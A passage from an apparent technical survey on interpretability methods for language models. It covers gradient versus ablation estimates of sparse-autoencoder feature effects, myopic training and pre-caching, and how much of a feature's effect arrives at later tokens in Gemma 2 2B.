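Computing an absolute total takes more backward passes. For feature C in the invented example, one backward pass returns only the signed total of 0.03, which isn't enough to work out the absolute total of 0.51. The researcher has to run a separate backward pass from the loss at each readout and take absolute values before adding. Each pass still covers every feature and source position at once.

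The table compares the approximate costs for a 1,000-token text in which 100 features fire at each token and 5,000 different features fire somewhere.

| Method | What it gives | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate each firing separately | Every E(t,s), exactly | 100,000 forward |
| Ablate each feature wherever it fires | Each feature's joint effect, exactly | 5,000 forward |
| One ordinary backward pass | Estimated signed totals | 1 forward, 1 backward |
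| One ordinary and one blocked backward pass | Estimated own-position and later-position effects | 2 forward, 2 backward |
| One backward pass per readout | Every E(t,s), estimated | 1 forward, 1,000 backward |

### Saturation, large ablations and cancellation

A gradient measures how the loss responds to a small change in an activation, but ablation removes the activation entirely. A gradient-based estimate of the ablation's effect can therefore be far off if the loss curves a lot between the original activation and the ablated one.

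The gradient estimate is especially inaccurate for attention. When only one key changes, the attention weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a token's score is 6 points above the level at which it would get half of a head's attention, so it gets 99.75%. If an ablation lowers the score by 6, the weight falls by 0.50, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues call this saturation, and it can make an important feature look useless. On the steep middle part of the curve, the gradient can instead predict too large a change. These errors probably affect the later-position part of the total more, because a feature can only affect later positions through attention.

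Kramár and colleagues correct for saturation by recomputing the attention weights exactly with the changed key or query. They then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. For all keys and queries together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. But they designed the correction for whole keys and queries. Applying it to each feature would take considerably more computation, because a token has one key per head but may have a hundred active features.

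Predictions can saturate too. Suppose the correct next token has a probability of 90% and a feature adds 5 to its logit. Ablating the feature lowers the probability to 5.7% and raises the loss by 2.76 nats, but the gradient estimate of that increase is only 0.50 nats.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the full activation and zero. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which in this example gives 2.97, much closer to the true value. Ten gradients take more compute than ablating a single firing, so the method saves time only when many features share the same passes. But if the researcher scales down all the features in a layer together, each estimate becomes that feature's share of the effect of removing them all, which may differ from the effect of removing that feature alone.

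Small errors also matter a lot when large effects cancel. Suppose a feature helps by 1.00 nats through one path and hurts by 0.90 through another, for a true total of 0.10. If the harm is overestimated by 10%, at 0.99, the estimated total falls to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found neurons with this kind of cancellation. For two of those with the worst gradient estimates, the direct-path effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect. A signed total over a long text has the same problem whenever an effect at the feature's own position and an effect at a later position have opposite signs.

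Their remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, which removes some of the cancellation. It then averages the absolute values of the estimates, with a small correction for the dropped layer. This average is good for finding components that a single gradient would miss, but it doesn't estimate the signed total effect or separate the effects at different readout positions.

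Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to rank the parts of the model, then ablate the top candidates to measure their actual effects. They also intervene on random groups of the remaining parts to check whether the ranking missed anything important. The same approach would work for later-position effects, where the random check seems essential because saturated attention could hide the features the researcher is looking for.

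### KL divergence and averages over many texts

A first-order gradient estimate of a feature's effect on KL divergence is always zero, however large the true effect. This is because KL divergence can't be negative and is zero when nothing has changed, so the unablated model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

Signed loss has the same problem, though less obviously. When a model's predictions match the true distribution of the text, the average change in loss equals the KL divergence, so the average gradient of the loss must also be zero. Gradient estimates for individual texts can be large, but the positive and negative ones should cancel as the researcher averages over more text, even if ablating the feature would clearly raise the average loss.

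Real models don't match the text perfectly, so the average won't be exactly zero, but it may reflect the model's errors more than the feature's importance. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* reports that gradient scores for ordinary next-token prediction were around 10⁻⁸ on web text, compared with 10⁻² on its two tasks. We would expect a gap of this kind if the average is near zero on general text, although differences in how the two scores are scaled may explain some of it. Averaged gradient estimates seem much more reliable for a narrow task, where the researcher always measures the same kind of answer, than for general text.

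For KL divergence, the usual fix is to include the curvature. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* uses a second-order approximation based on the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive a predicted distribution is to changes in its logits. If d is the vector of changes that an ablation at t makes to the logits at readout s, and p is the model's predicted distribution there, then

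$$D(t,s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^\top F\, d, \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top$$

This is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its predicted probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, which is right because the probabilities don't change. In the earlier example, where removing a weight lowered the logit of a 30% token by 1, the estimate is ½ × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.105 nats, and the exact KL divergence is 0.09. The approximation is still inaccurate for large ablations. When the logit of a 90% token falls by 5, the estimate is 1.13 nats, but the exact value is 2.26.

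In a one-layer model, the logit changes are easy to compute. In a deep one, computing them at every later token for each firing would take about as much work as the ablations themselves. A standard property of the Fisher matrix offers a cheaper way:

1. At each readout, draw a random next token from the model's own predictions.
2. Run one backward pass using the losses on these random tokens, while the model still reads the original text.
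3. Compute the usual gradient estimate for each firing, square it and halve it.
4. Repeat with new random tokens and average.

The average approaches the sum of the Fisher estimates over all readouts. For each readout, the estimate on a random token averages zero, and its average square is the variance in the formula. Because the draws at different readouts are independent, the products between readouts average to zero and only the squares remain. One draw is very noisy, but if many readouts contribute, about 50 draws reduce the typical error for a firing to around 20%. Repeating the procedure with the gradient blocked between positions gives the KL divergence at the source position, so the researcher can separate it from the KL divergence at later positions.

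### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed in their attribution graphs. This avoids the problem of saturated attention, but it changes which features get high scores.

Let v be the value a head reads at each token, and A the attention weight it gives that value. In the first attention layer after the source, ablating a feature at t can change the value at t and the weights, but not the values at other tokens. The change in the head's output at a later token s is

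$$A_{st}\,(v'_t - v_t) + \sum_{j \le s} (A'_{sj} - A_{sj})\, v'_j$$

where the primes mark quantities after the ablation. The first term is the change in what the head moves from t to s. The second is the change in where the head looks. Freezing the attention pattern keeps the first term and sets the second to zero.

Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" gives 80% of its attention to "Sally", and ablating the label "the last token was Aunt" lowers the pre-softmax attention score for "Sally" by 2. The head's attention to "Sally" falls to 35%, so 45 percentage points of attention move to other tokens. If the attention pattern is frozen, the label's measured effect excludes this shift and includes only what the label adds to the value at "Sally", which may be close to zero. The feature for the name keeps its measured effect because it is part of what the head copies. Freezing attention therefore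 tends to undervalue features that help later tokens find information, compared with features that contain the information.

The second term isn't always large. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* derives that the shift caused by changing a single attention score is proportional to the difference between the value at that token and the head's average output. If the other tokens contain the same information as "Sally", it makes little difference which token the head attends to.

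To measure how much of a feature's effect depends on attention patterns, a researcher can run the ablation twice, once with the patterns recomputed and once with the original patterns held fixed. The difference in loss between the two runs at each readout is the part of the effect that freezing leaves out. This includes the effect of attention changes at the source position, since the feature may change what its own token attends to. Comparing gradients with and without frozen attention takes much less compute, but a small difference between them is only weak evidence that the feature has little influence on attention, because the gradient can also miss that influence when attention is saturated.

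## Why models form features that are useful only later

The gradient that estimates a feature's effect on later losses also trains the model. Training lowers the losses at all positions together, so it can strengthen a feature like "the last token was Aunt" even if the feature barely helps at its own token. Wu and colleagues use the term "pre-caching" for when a model computes something at one token because it will help with predictions at later tokens.

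"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" contrasts pre-caching, in which training makes a model compute features that are useful only at later tokens, with a less striking explanation called breadcrumbs. For example, a feature indicating that the text is in French helps predict the next word and happens to help with later words too. Training would produce this feature even if the later losses had no weight, and the model could still use it at later tokens.

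Rofin and colleagues add a third possibility, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a model must detect whether a bracket is open in order to predict the closing one. The weights that compute this run at every token, including in the middle of a word, where no bracket could come next. The feature appears there because it is useful at other positions, whether or not it is used at any later token.

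### Training without credit for later predictions

Write θ_i for the model's weights as it uses them at position i. The training gradient, split by position as before, is then

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_j L_j = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} L_j$$

In a grid with a row for each i and a column for each j, the own-position terms lie on the diagonal, and the later-position terms, which reward pre-caching, lie above it. A text with 64 predictions has 64 terms on the diagonal and 2,016 above it. When Wu and colleagues measured both parts in Pythia-410M at checkpoints saved during training, the diagonal part was consistently larger despite having fewer terms.

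Myopic training drops the terms above the diagonal by blocking gradients as described earlier. A myopic model can still attend to earlier tokens, but training doesn't reward it for making those tokens more useful to later ones. Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. They prove that myopic training finds a myopic optimum, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have. In practice, researchers estimate the gap from two training runs, one myopic and one ordinary.

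The gap can be small even when there is a lot of pre-caching. An ordinary model might lose a lot of accuracy at current tokens to gain slightly more at later ones, and the two effects would nearly cancel in the average loss. To check for this, Wu and colleagues train another model, which they call "locally myopic". It takes the hidden states of earlier tokens from a frozen ordinary model and optimises only its own next-token predictions. If the ordinary model loses much accuracy at current tokens, the locally myopic model should do clearly better.

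### Tasks that require preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which pre-caching should pay off. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The model only has to copy its input when the switch is off, but it needs the sines of the previous ten inputs when the switch is on. The sine of x_n is never useful at position n, but a two-layer model can compute it there in the first layer so that later positions can use it in the second. Otherwise, the model would have to compute ten sines at once in its last layer.

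At p = 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.0030 and the myopic model 1.03. These losses are divided by p, and a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. A linear probe (a linear readout fitted to the hidden states) could recover the sine of the current input from the ordinary model's hidden states after its first layer. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance that no later position needs a given sine. The ordinary model still learned to compute these sines and reached a loss of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model.

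This is strong evidence that transformers can pre-cache. It doesn't show how often they do so on text, since a small model can hardly succeed at this task without pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on a less artificial task, multiplying numbers written out digit by digit. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model got 99% exactly right and the myopic model 26%. They also padded five-digit numbers with extra zeros. Predicting the next padding zero is trivial, so any useful work at those tokens must help the model predict later ones. With more padding, the ordinary model improved, but the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, probably in part because the longer input made it harder to attend to the right digits.

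### How much pre-caching there is in language models

On ordinary text the gap is much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 64-token passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The locally myopic model reached 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model, which suggests that preparing for later tokens barely worsens the ordinary model's predictions at the current one.

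There was still some trade-off. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the start of a passage, because it could use all its computation to predict the next token, but it fell behind as the context grew. Passages of 64 tokens may also understate the value of pre-caching, since a feature has few later tokens to help predict.

Wu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap grew with model size. They started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints because they didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch. Myopic fine-tuning stops rewarding pre-cached features but may not remove them, so these gaps probably understate the effect.

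The Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the same argument about gradients and mentions a similar experiment comparing four ordinary and four myopic transformers, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more at larger ones, but the post gives no figures and calls the experiments preliminary. This is weak evidence, though it agrees with the Pythia result and apparently doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

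If predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete for space in the same hidden state, giving each job its own hidden state should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues tested this in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) by inserting an extra "predict" token after every input token. The model makes its prediction at the extra token, and beyond a window of 64 tokens, later positions can read only the input tokens. This lowered the loss at every model size they tried, by 0.042 nats at 53 million parameters and 0.068 nats at 1.7 billion.

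Much of that gain comes from the extra computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a version with the same extra tokens in which a single token both made the prediction and stored the lasting information. Separating the two jobs beat this version by 0.019 to 0.021 nats across the five model sizes, with no upward trend, so the total gain grows with scale because of the extra computation. The benefit of separation is close to the 0.02 nats Wu and colleagues found with their locally myopic model, although the two experiments measure somewhat different things. A model can therefore depend more on pre-caching as it grows without a much larger increase in loss at the current token.

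Evidence that models plan ahead is harder to interpret. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) studied Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that plan have features for a word they have not yet written, such as "accountant", and these features cause them to write "an" rather than "a" first. This ability increases with scale. But a feature that determines the choice between "a" and "an" already helps with the next token, so it could be a breadcrumb that myopic training would reward too. On rhyming couplets, where a planned word might go unused for a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen found that even the large models seldom planned far ahead.

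How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes before an output shared with the codes for later tokens. On tasks governed by local syntax, they shared information mostly with the code for the next token, but on tasks that required a longer horizon, the shared information extended further ahead. This fits the contrast between multiplication and ordinary text, but the codes could contain information about later tokens for any of the three reasons.

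### Which part of the gradient builds a feature

Myopic training can't separate breadcrumbs from circuit sharing. A myopic model might learn a feature because it helps prediction at position 50. Since all positions share the same weights, the model might also compute the feature at position 20, and later positions might then read it from there. Wu and colleagues would count this as breadcrumbs, even though the feature did not help the prediction at position 20.

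Rofin and colleagues separate the two by asking how the gradient reaches the weights. Pick one layer and position i, and let "sg" mark a loss whose gradient can't pass through the residual-stream vector there. The full gradient then splits into

$$\text{direct} = \nabla L_i - \nabla L_i^{\text{sg}}, \qquad \text{pre-cached} = \sum_{j>i}\left(\nabla L_j - \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}\right), \qquad \text{shared} = \sum_j \nabla L_j^{\text{sg}}$$

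The direct part passes through the chosen vector to the prediction at i, and the pre-cached part passes through it to later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through the vector, but it still changes the feature at i because it changes weights that the model uses there.

To find which part of the gradient produced a feature, researchers train a model and fit a linear probe for the feature. They then train the model again with the same random seed and the same data in the same order. At each step, they calculate how far each part of the gradient moves the feature towards its final form. The sum over the whole run is that part's influence on the feature. The method needs a second training run with many extra gradients, so they use it only on small models.

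The researchers can also remove circuit sharing by giving the model one set of weights for the first part of a sequence and another for the rest. They tried this on two toy tasks that begin with ten random tokens. In "Majority", the model must then produce the most frequent token. In "Conditioned Majority", the task described earlier, it must produce the token that most often followed "A". In both tasks, the relevant feature is useless for predicting the random tokens. Probes recovered the feature at those tokens least reliably when the researchers removed both pre-caching and circuit sharing, and restoring either one made recovery more reliable.

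The tasks differ in whether the model needs pre-caching. Majority needs only one step of attention, and myopic models solved it with 96 to 100% accuracy. Conditioned Majority needs two steps, as induction does, and myopic models got stuck at 76% while ordinary models reached at least 99%. Even so, pre-caching clearly drove the "preceding token is A" feature only in the model with separate weights. The model with shared weights showed no clear pattern, and Rofin and colleagues suspect that it found a shortcut.

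#### Othello

OthelloGPT is a transformer trained on the moves of randomly played games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. It never sees the board, yet researchers can recover much of the board's state from its activations. Some of this information is irrelevant to the next prediction, because flipping the piece on a given square often wouldn't change the legal moves. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer version and measured influence separately for squares that did and didn't affect the legal moves. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

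| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For irrelevant squares, the direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, but the model still learns them through the other two parts. It represents them less well than relevant squares, and the gap grows in deeper layers. This helps explain why other researchers found OthelloGPT's representation of the board to be both real and fragile.

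Circuit sharing seems to matter more than pre-caching here. This is plausible because a square that is irrelevant on one move is often relevant on another, and the model tracks it with the same weights both times. However, the estimates come from a single training run, and the interval for direct influence is wide enough that direct influence could be as large as pre-cached influence.

#### Children's stories

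Rofin and colleagues then trained four-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The myopic models reached a loss of 3.29 and the ordinary ones 2.53. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well in both, and direct influence on these features was clearly larger than pre-cached influence. The exception was a feature for a token's position in the story, whose pre-cached influence was larger than its direct influence in the middle layers.

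This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found, even though the model is much smaller and their scaling trend would suggest a smaller gap. The data and the length of training differ, but the way the two groups block gradients may matter more. Wu and colleagues block the gradient at the earlier tokens' hidden states, so the model can still learn which keys and values to compute from them. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking it at the keys and values themselves. Training can then adjust the key and value weights only through each token's attention to itself, so the model gets much less feedback on how to read other tokens and would do worse even if pre-caching were useless.

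The 0.76 therefore probably overstates how much these models depend on pre-caching. The finding about syntax is more convincing, since the probes worked well despite the harsher restriction. But the experiment doesn't identify what pre-caching contributes to the loss. Apart from syntax, the researchers tested only the one positional feature.

### Being used later and being learned for later use

An ablation measures what a feature does in the finished model, which may not be why the model learned it. Suppose ablating the "this text is in French" feature raises the loss by 0.05 nats at its own token and by a total of 2 nats over the next 200 tokens. The later effect is forty times larger, mostly because it is summed over more tokens, but the benefit at the feature's own token may have been enough for training to produce it.

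A feature with a large later-position effect and almost no own-position effect is a better candidate for pre-caching, but its own-position effect is still worth checking everywhere it fires. If the feature helps predict the next token at some positions, circuit sharing could have made it fire at the others too, and later predictions could then have come to depend on it there. If it never helps predict the next token, pre-caching is much more likely.

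Rofin and colleagues derive a link between ablation effects and the influence of each part of the gradient, but it holds only near the end of training, and those influences can be different earlier. In the TinyStories models, pre-caching began to affect the positional feature only partway through training, so a researcher who examined an early checkpoint would have reached a different conclusion from one who examined the last.

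Because of circuit sharing, a feature can also be present at a token without having much effect anywhere. In the Majority task, the model represents "the most frequent token so far" while it is still reading random tokens, mostly because of the shared part of the gradient. Ablating the feature at the fifth token would probably change nothing, because the sixth token is random and the model can count the original tokens again when it later needs the majority. At the fifteenth token, the same feature determines the prediction. If a researcher averages over every token where the feature is active, the activations that have no effect will lower the score of a feature the model needs for the task.

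## How much of a feature's effect arrives later in trained models

Training can produce features that matter mainly at later tokens. To find out how common they are in a finished model and how large their later effects get, researchers have to ablate features one at a time and compare each feature's effect at the source token with its effects at later tokens. Two studies report this comparison, both for Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer open model from Google. One covers most of the features at a single layer, and the other compares four layers.

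### The delayed-to-immediate ratio

Rofin and colleagues divide the KL divergence summed over later tokens by the KL divergence at the source:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{s>t} D(t,s)}{D(t,t)}$$

If an ablation causes a KL divergence of 0.2 nats at the source position and 0.1 nats summed over later positions, Q is 0.5. The share of the total effect that arrives later is Q/(1+Q), which is a third in this case and a half when Q is 1.

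Q doesn't measure the size of an effect. A feature with an effect of 0.001 nats at the source and 0.01 nats afterwards has a Q of 10. Another with an effect of 2 nats at the source and 0.5 nats afterwards has a Q of 0.25, although its later effect is fifty times larger.

### Most features of one layer in Gemma 2 2B

Rofin and colleagues measured Q for an SAE with 16,384 features on the residual stream at layer 15. For each feature, they collected texts that activate it strongly from Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, and removed near-duplicates. They then ablated the feature at its peak and measured the effects over the next ten tokens. For the 14,565 features that passed their cutoff of 0.05 nats, they averaged Q over the texts.

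The cutoff they applied almost certainly included the source, although its printed formula seems to add up only the later positions. A cutoff on later positions alone would have removed many features with low Q, yet the lowest Q they report is 0.002. If that feature's later effects averaged at least 0.05 nats, its KL divergence at the source would have to reach 20 nats or more in some text, far more than removing one feature could plausibly cause.

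The table shows some features from both ends of the distribution and from near its peak, with shortened versions of their automatically generated descriptions.

| Q | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS code that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
| 0.006 | French pronouns and verb forms |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.227 | Events or gatherings |
| 0.663 | Poverty and marginalised communities |
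| 757 | Colons and other punctuation |
| 1,854 | Software licences and permissions |
| 13,711 | Class and method definitions in code |

Rofin and colleagues drew their examples of typical features from the range between 0.1 and 1.1, where 9% to 52% of the effect measured within ten tokens arrives after the source. A researcher who checks only the next prediction therefore misses that share of the effect for a typical feature at this layer.

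Many of the features at both extremes concern code, so Rofin and colleagues tested whether formal features, meaning those tied to code, maths or text structure, have more extreme values of Q in general. They used a small language model to sort the features by their descriptions, then fitted a normal distribution to the logarithm of Q in each group. The fitted standard deviation was 1.63 ± 0.03 for the formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest. About two thirds of formal features should therefore have a Q within a factor of 5.1 of their group's median, compared with a factor of 3.4 for the others.

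We can also use these spreads to roughly guess how many features act mostly later, meaning they have a Q above 1. If the median Q in both groups is 0.33, the middle of the typical range on a logarithmic scale, then about 25% of formal features and 18% of the others would act mostly later. The guess depends heavily on the assumed median, but it suggests that these features are a sizeable minority.

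### What makes the extreme ratios so extreme

The ten highest of the 14,565 values run from 757 to 13,711, while a log-normal distribution with that median would put the highest somewhere in the hundreds. This may be partly because Rofin and colleagues averaged the ratios, so a single text in which the feature has almost no effect at the source can determine the average.

Suppose that in each of nine texts, ablating a feature changes the loss by 0.1 nats at the source position and 0.05 nats afterwards, so Q is 0.5 in each. In a tenth text, the model is almost certain of the next token, so the ablation changes the loss by only 0.00001 nats at the source, but by 0.1 nats afterwards. Q is 10,000 in that text, and the average Q over all ten is about 1,000. Dividing the total later effect by the total source effect gives 0.61 instead.

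Some kinds of feature often have tiny effects at the source. In Liu and Deng's tests, features that pointed at no particular output token had a median KL divergence between 0.0001 and 0.005 nats at the source, depending on the layer. A feature with the median effect would have a Q between 10 and 500 if its later effects totaled just 0.05 nats. Since their texts end at the source, we don't know whether any of these features had later effects that large.

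Predictable text may also explain some of the wider spread among formal features. Code is full of tokens that the syntax nearly determines. Q is high when the next token is one of these, because the effect at the source is small, and low when the ten tokens after that are predictable, because the later effects are small. Rofin and colleagues prefer the explanation that processing code requires several steps of attention and so depends more on pre-caching. Both explanations could be true, and comparing features only at tokens where the model is about equally uncertain would help to separate them.

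The researchers also checked the link to formal text without relying on the descriptions. In the test mentioned earlier, strengthening high-Q features made the model write more code and punctuation, but strengthening low-Q features did not, even though several of the very lowest respond to code. The researchers then regrouped all features by what they made the model write. The spread of Q was 1.48 for features that produced more code than the median feature and 1.43 for the rest. For punctuation, the figures were 1.52 and 1.35. Both differences are in the same direction as the original one (1.63 against 1.23) but much smaller, so the check supports the link only weakly.

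### Later effects and predicting several tokens ahead

Rofin and colleagues tested whether features with high Q are the ones that reveal which tokens are coming. They trained a linear map that takes the residual-stream vector at one token and predicts a token up to five places beyond the next one. They then measured how closely each feature's reading direction lined up with the directions the map used most. At every distance, features with higher Q tended to line up less closely.

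Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation. The result counts against the idea that high-Q features are mainly stored guesses about upcoming words.

These features may still be useful later, because a feature can help later predictions without indicating what they will be. For example, the label "the last token was Aunt" doesn't indicate which word comes five tokens after "Sally", so it wouldn't help a linear map predict that word.

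The test also compares look-ahead with a ratio, Q, which is a feature's later effect divided by its effect at the source. A topic feature might have an effect of 1 nat at the source and 0.5 nats afterwards, while a label has effects of 0.01 and 0.1 nats. The topic feature has the larger later effect, but its Q is twenty times lower. Correlating look-ahead with the later effect itself could therefore give a different result.

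### Later effects shrink with depth

The results for layer 15 may not carry over to other layers. In August 2026, Noël reported ablations of 300 features at each of four depths in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs of the same width and similar sparsity. Noël compared the KL divergence three tokens after the source with that at the source. To keep a few huge ratios from dominating, Noël took each feature's median at both positions, then the median over features at each position, and divided the later result by the one at the source.

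| Layer | Layers remaining | KL three tokens later, relative to source | Power-law prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 | 0.760 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 | used for the fit |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 | used for the fit |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

The ratio falls by a factor of 18 from the first row to the last, with most of the drop after layer 12. This fits the layer-skipping experiments described earlier. At layer 24 only one attention layer remains, so all of the last 2% must have passed through it.

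Before running the test, Noël predicted that the ratio would follow a power law in the number of remaining layers, to within a factor of 1.5. The prediction was too high by a factor of about 2 at layer 5 and too low by a factor of 8.4 at layer 24. Noël also predicted a ratio above 0.5 at layer 5 and below 0.02 at layer 24, and both predictions failed, the second narrowly. Noël correctly predicted only that the ratio would fall from each tested layer to the next. Four numbers in random order would do that one time in 24, so the evidence for a steady decline is modest, although the gap between the two shallow layers and the two deep ones is large.

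We also can't tell from a ratio whether the later effects get smaller or the effects at the source get larger. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* gives some reason to suspect that the effects at the source get larger. Across six models, ablating features in early layers mostly disrupted the layers that followed, while ablating them in late layers changed the output directly. Noël warns against reading the falling ratio as evidence that deep features act more directly. Publishing the two KL divergences separately at each depth would show which of them changes.

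The two studies' results roughly agree where they can be compared. Interpolating between Noël's figures for layers 12 and 19 on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.19 for layer 15. If the effect stayed at that level for ten tokens, Q would be about 1.9, somewhat above the typical range of 0.1 to 1.1. This is probably because effects already fade within the ten tokens, but the studies also used different texts and averaged differently.

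### The first token

The first token of a text is the hardest case to measure because its later effects can be very large. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there. An attention head's weights must add up to one, so even when no token is useful to the head, the weight has to go somewhere. It often goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps a model from mixing too much information between tokens.

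The model prepares the first token for this role. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly every model tested, the first position develops extremely large activations in the middle layers, regardless of which token is there. Because the first token can attend only to itself, each attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. This reliably pushes its vector in the direction that triggers the large activations.

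Gao and colleagues found in 2024 that the residual-stream vector at the first token in GPT-2 was more than ten times as long as those at other tokens, except in the earliest and last layers. Their SAEs reconstructed it with an unusually small relative error. Yet in the layers where it was this long, replacing it with its reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than doing the same at other tokens. They suggest that attention at later tokens uses these large activations, which do little for the prediction at the first token. This remains a hypothesis because they didn't measure the harm separately at each prediction position, but it fits other researchers' findings on attention sinks.

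If this is right, a feature that causes the large activations would have a very high Q, and a ten-token window would capture only a small part of its effect. The SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on a middle-to-late layer of GPT-2 always contained a feature for the first position. This feature usually had an activation close to 14.7 at the first token and fired much more weakly, with no obvious pattern, at many later tokens. A researcher who ablates the feature where it fires most strongly will ablate it only at the first token, while one who excludes that token will measure only the weak activations and probably conclude that the feature does nothing.

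Noël recommends dropping special tokens before computing any pooled statistic, because the first token can dominate an average over all tokens. For one of Google's released SAEs, the reconstruction explained a fraction 0.86 of the variance in the model's vectors when Noël left out the first position. Including that position changed the figure to −3.5, which means that the squared error was 4.5 times the variance.

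It is better to leave the first token out of the averages than to remove it from the text. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that without the BOS token, Gemma 2 2B no longer develops its very large activations, and every Gemma model tested predicts text less well. Ablations on such text would measure a model that isn't working normally. It is also better to report the first token's effects separately, because otherwise the features that set up the sink disappear from the results.

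Even a separate measurement might miss most of the effect. In Noël's data, the cosine similarity between the first token's vector and its reconstruction is only 0.44, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Even with the best rescaling, the reconstruction would account for only 19% of the vector's squared length. Ablating a feature leaves the part that the reconstruction misses in place, so the researcher would also need to ablate the reconstruction error at that token.

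Dropping the first position doesn't remove every sink either. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, periods and newlines can also attend mostly to themselves and develop the same large activations. Filtering by the length of the residual-stream vector would catch these tokens. Rofin and colleagues don't mention excluding special tokens. Most of their highest-Q features respond to code, so the BOS token probably doesn't explain the extreme values, but sinks at punctuation or line breaks could have contributed.

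### Effects beyond ten tokens

A feature's influence could continue well past a ten-token window. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) studies how a model behaves after reading different prompts followed by the same continuation. Under the theorem's assumptions, the prompt's influence on the next prediction after t shared tokens is at most roughly proportional to 1/t, ignoring logarithmic factors. In experiments, the trace of the prompt in the model's hidden states faded about as quickly as the trace of a one-word change.

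The theorem still allows a large cumulative effect, because the sum of its limits at each token grows without bound as the text gets longer. How much of the effect a short window misses depends on the measure. If an ablation changes the logits at later tokens by an amount that falls as one over the distance, absolute changes in loss fall at about the same rate, and the first ten tokens contain only 39% of the total over 1,000 tokens. KL divergence scales with the square of the logit change, so the first ten tokens contain 94% of it. KL divergence is also never negative, whether the ablation raises or lowers the loss, so we don't know how many of the high-Q features help the model on balance.

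Long-range effects may also be concentrated at a few tokens. *Beyond the Opening* (2026) examined how the first token of a model's written reasoning affects the length of that reasoning. The effect persisted when the text in between was held fixed, and predictions were sensitive to the first token at only a small fraction of positions. Blocking attention at those positions reduced the differences in length. The experiment changed whole tokens in three related models, so it is indirect evidence about features, but it shows that an effect can be small at most positions and still matter far into a text. A feature whose effect followed this pattern would look negligible both in a ten-token window and in an average over all later positions.

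Other evidence suggests that distant tokens usually matter less. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that the further back a part of the prompt was, the less information its hidden states shared with the model's next-token decision. Most of the information the last part shared came from the final token. But this measures where the information is when the model makes its prediction, and attention may have brought it to the final token from much earlier ones.

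### Information spread over several tokens

Both Gemma studies ablate a feature at one source position at a time, which probably makes later effects look smaller than they are. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B sequences generated by a process with hidden states. To predict the next symbol, the model must track which state the process is likely to be in. The paper replaced the model's residual-stream vectors at some tokens with vectors from a different sequence and checked whether the prediction switched to match the other sequence.

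Replacing the vector at the current token switched the prediction almost completely. Replacing only the previous token's vector did very little, even though this changed everything the model represented there, not just one feature. But replacing the previous four to six vectors together was often enough to switch the prediction, especially when each symbol carried little information about the hidden state and the model had to combine evidence from many symbols.

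Ablating only one of these earlier tokens at a time would show almost no later effect, although together they can determine the prediction. The measured effect at the source is less affected, because the model makes that prediction from the vector the researcher changed. Q is therefore probably too low for information that the model stores in several places.

### Transcoders and larger models

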